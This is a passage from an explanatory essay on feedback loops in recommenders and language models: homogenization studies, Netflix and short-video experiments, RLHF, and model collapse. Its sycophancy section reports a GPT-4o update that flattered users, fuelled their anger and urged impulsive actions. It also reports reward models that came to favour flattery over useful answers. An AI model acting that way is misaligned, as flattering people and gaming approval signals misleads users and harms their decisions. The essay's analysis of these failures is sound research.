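This calculation assumes the lists are independent, but they may not be. Newspapers often learn about killings from the police, so a case on one list is more likely to be on the other. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. A woman whose family never reports her missing may have almost no chance of appearing on either list, and the calculation cannot account for such cases. A count based on news coverage may also underrepresent women whose deaths attract little attention.

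Hardt and colleagues point out that individual users can rarely learn much about everyone else on a platform, but a group can pool its members' data to estimate what the platform's population looks like. Larger groups get better estimates. Freelancers on a job platform could use these estimates to check whether a model treats people with similar experience differently, without first changing any of the model's inputs.

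A separate record does not by itself change a provider's decisions. Waze will send the same number of cars past a school even if parents keep a log of near misses. But the parents could take that log to the town council, which can install speed bumps. In the Phenomenal World interview, Overdorf notes that a small town could once take a traffic problem to the state's highway administration, but now it also has to persuade a private company that its algorithm is doing harm.

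## Whether recommenders and language models narrow what they learn from

A video platform gets a signal from its viewers every few seconds, whereas Waze gets none from the residents of Leonia. Chatbot companies collect ratings from their users and train their models on text from across the internet. These providers have far more data than a lender with 600 repayment records, but their systems help produce it. Viewers react to what the platform shows them, users rate what the chatbot writes, and chatbots now write some of the internet's text.

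### Clicks on what the platform shows

A recommender can record a click only on something it has shown. Suppose a viewer would play 60% of the chess videos and 50% of the cooking videos in her feed, and the platform shows her 10 chess videos and 90 cooking videos. She plays 6 chess videos and 45 cooking videos. An engineer who counts plays will conclude that she much prefers cooking. Dividing plays by the number of videos shown correctly indicates that she prefers chess, but this works only if the platform has kept a record of what it showed and has shown her some chess.

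Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a platform keeps retraining on such data. In each round, ten new items appeared and each of 100 users chose one item. User $u$ chose the item $i$ with the highest value of

$$\text{rank}_i^{-0.8} \times P_{ui}$$

where $P_{ui}$ is how much the user expects to like the item and $\text{rank}_i$ is its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen. The users' tastes never changed.

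The researchers measured how far each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user, then compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the platform trained its algorithm only once, users' choices became slightly too alike and then recovered. When it retrained every round, all four realistic algorithms made choices more alike than users' tastes justified, with no corresponding benefit to users. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices had converged the most. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to account for past recommendations made users better off and their choices less alike.

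This shows that retraining can make people's choices more alike, but the users had to pick something every round and could not leave. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of monthly retraining and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. Each person's choices became less varied over time at every setting, including when nobody followed the recommendations.

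The recommender may not be what narrows users' choices. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were items popular with everyone and another 40% were their own past favourites, which could narrow their choices without an algorithm. The music listeners who followed recommendations more often ended up with more varied habits than those who followed them less. The Amazon customers as a group, however, converged on the same products. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly purchases were spread across products, rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did.

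### Experiments on real platforms

Netflix has tested whether improvements to its recommender concentrate viewing on hits. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 8.6 million subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the existing recommender for 60 days, while the other received every update. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding the squares, which gives 0.5 for two equally popular titles and 0.01 for a hundred.

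The updates reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of plays by 1.2%. Subscribers also watched slightly more and played 1.2% more distinct titles. The top 5% of titles lost share, mostly to moderately popular ones, while the share of the least popular half hardly changed. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data about other titles. A better algorithm needs less data to find a title's audience, but there is still too little data about the least popular titles.

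This is good evidence against the idea that recommenders inevitably narrow what people watch. It doesn't measure the feedback loop, because both groups used a recommender that had learned from years of its own recommendations. All the researchers worked for Netflix. Similarly, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model and Netflix data to estimate that ranking titles by popularity would reduce engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse.

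An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms gives more direct evidence of a blind spot. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made these videos more likely to appear in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Each person received at most one boosted video, while a typical user is served about 400 videos a day.

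Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, the share of games in people's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, the share of celebrity entertainment was 0.6% higher, and the share of books was 2.4% lower. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders worked as accidental exploration, and the recommender then offered more videos of related kinds.

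Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Games gained much more than celebrity content did, and people who had started staying up later may have watched different things at night. Luo and colleagues found that the platform changed what it recommended and that users played a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category, so both the recommender and its users may have changed. If their explanation is right, better information about viewers' tastes helped the platform keep them awake, although the recommender had no measure of whether they needed sleep.

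Other researchers have looked for filter bubbles, feeds that narrow to what a person already likes. They often use automated accounts with fixed interests. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) found that TikTok typically began to favour a bot's interests within the first 200 videos, and that diversity then declined gradually. In *PersonaAct* (2026), two simulated users of the Chinese platform Bilibili saw diversity fall by 20% and 40% after 800 interactions. But *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok viewing clustered on a few topics for short periods, and that these topics kept changing, so viewing covered a much broader range over time. Bots with fixed interests may therefore exaggerate long-term narrowing. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such audits are hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly.

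A narrower feed might also shift what people want towards what the platform already predicts they want. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube. In three of their four experiments, after each political video, some participants got three suggestions from the same side as the video and one from the other, while others got two of each. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Participants watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out slower changes.

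The evidence shows that recommenders shape the data they learn from, and Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can make them miss real demand. It is plausible that some algorithms steadily narrow a feed each time the platform retrains them, but the evidence doesn't support this as a general rule, and the Netflix results count against it.

### Learning from users' approval

Chatbot companies train their models partly on what people like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

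OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

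OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same kind of signal it had used in training. The medical algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had a similar weakness, since it did well when tested against costs. If a chatbot encourages a user to quit her job and she gives the answer a thumbs-up, the rating stays the same even if she regrets quitting six months later.

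OpenAI noticed the problem within days by monitoring early use and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The episode is strong evidence that a provider can mistake approval for quality. OpenAI withdrew the model after one round of training, so the episode isn't evidence of a loop that gets worse with each round.

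A small bias in people's ratings can grow a lot even in a single round of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training a language model to raise that score can amplify the bias.

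A standard version of the method shows by how much. Training penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for agreeing, the odds that the chatbot agrees become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time and the chatbot originally agrees half the time. A standard reward model would give a $\Delta r$ of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained chatbot agrees 88% of the time. With a stronger penalty, $\beta$ at 0.5, it agrees 60% of the time.

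The ratings also have gaps, because most users don't rate every answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes a model trained to predict which responses would get a thumbs-up. Users often left the chatbot's clarifying questions unrated and then rated the final answer, so the model came to favour long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was exchanging pleasantries, so the model learned to reward flattery. The proportion of positive ratings varied between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, which let the model score responses by task instead of quality.

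The developers concluded that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target. They still use the predictions as one of several scores when ranking sample responses, which reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. Researchers are also studying factors other than ratings. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the problem from preference data to personalised chatbots.

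There is therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery. It is plausible but unproven that this training also leads users to expect flattery and rate it still more highly in the next round.

### Model collapse

Language models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the danger with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls. The new die can't produce a 2, and neither can any later die made the same way.

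Ten rolls have a 73% chance of missing at least one of the six numbers. Each new die can lose more numbers but never regain one, so after enough rounds only one number is left.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the equivalent process in AI "model collapse". Rare content disappears first. If a topic makes up one document in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 90% chance of leaving it out. Later, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Finite samples are the main cause, but a model may also be too simple to represent the data, or the training method may fail to find the best fit. These errors can build up from one generation of models to the next.

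Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when language models are trained on the output of earlier ones. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, the models got worse at predicting real text, a loss they describe as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" (perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well). When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

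### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the first of those experiments, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that text on the internet accumulates instead, and show that accumulation changes the result.

Their mathematical example is linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of $d$ features. The first model learns from $T$ real examples whose outcomes contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each model then generates $T$ new outcomes, with fresh noise, for the next. If every dataset replaces the last, the error of the $n$th model is

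$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

Each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the modeller keeps all the old data, the error is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total, so their noise moves the model $1/i$ as far as the first round's noise does. Error depends on the square of that distance, so round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first round. These additions shrink fast enough that the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value, however many rounds follow.

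Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in which the dataset keeps growing but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The terms are then $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$, and the total grows slowly but without limit. The table compares the three cases with 10 features, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1.

| Model | Replace old data | Growing dataset, all from the latest model | Keep all old data |
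|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (real data only) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10th | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100th | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | None | None | 0.164 |

A larger dataset doesn't prevent collapse unless the original data stay in it. Even then, the generated data do some harm and are no substitute for new observations. The tenth model has an error of 0.155, compared with 0.10 for the first model, which learned from 111 real examples. If all 1,110 examples had been real, the error would have been about 0.009.

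Experiments with small language models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with between 9 million and 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, later models did worse. When it was added to the previous data, they did as well or better. (The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment didn't start with human writing.)

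For images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the deterioration, and the models lost details such as glasses while keeping broader features. Models can therefore lose rare details even when their average error stays within a limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

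### Which case is closer to practice

Later work agrees that keeping real data matters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is unavoidable when generated data completely replace real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic test that adds new real data at each stage, while their share falls from 100% to about 15% over six stages. It argues that companies train new models mainly to take in new real data, so a test without any leaves out the main reason for training.

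Old text remains when people publish new text, and developers have been training models on more text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. This looks much more like accumulating data than replacing it.

AI-generated text is now common online, though estimates of its share measure different things. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, cite one study in which 74.2% of new web pages contained some AI-generated material, and another that put the synthetic share of the active web at 30% to 40%. The first figure includes pages with only a little AI text. Neither figure measures what companies train on, because companies can filter out pages or give more weight to trusted sources. Satharasi and Iyengar also found that online text was becoming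 more alike before the public began using chatbots, perhaps because of earlier translation software, so chatbots can't be the only cause.

It is well established that models collapse when model output completely replaces the original training data, but there is no good evidence that companies train their models this way. A slower loss of rare topics and styles is plausible, because adding model output to the original data preserves what is typical better than it preserves the details. This loss would be hard to notice with tests that average over common questions.

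Keeping old training data offers less protection when a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. *RAG Collapse* finds that a model's responses become less varied when the documents it retrieves are ones it wrote. This can happen without retraining. A search tool that also returned older or human-written sources would help, if it could identify them.

### Public questions and private chats

Chatbots might also reduce the amount of new human writing. If a programmer asks on a public forum why her code fails, other people can read the question, compare the answers and correct them years later, and any AI developer can train a model on the discussion. If she asks a chatbot instead, only its provider has the conversation, and the provider won't know whether the advice worked unless she comes back to say so.

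This could become more serious if developers run out of high-quality text on the public internet. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they will do so between 2026 and 2032. Accumulation protects a model against runaway error, but it can't supply facts that nobody has published, such as facts about next year's software. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction to become more valuable as generated text spreads.

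Chatbots plausibly reduce public discussion in this way, but the size of the effect on later models is uncertain. Forum activity can fall for other reasons, so a fair test would compare similar forums whose users had different access to chatbots. The effect would also depend on which questions disappeared, because losing one of many requests for help with a common error would matter little, while losing the first report of a new error could leave later models without an answer.

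Companies that hold private chats could use them to replace some of the lost material, but those chats leave people out. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week at the time of the withdrawn update, so most of the world's population contributed nothing to its ratings. People who find a chatbot unhelpful in their language may stop using it, as non-native speakers did with voice assistants. Public forums also leave people out, but outsiders can examine them to find out who is missing.
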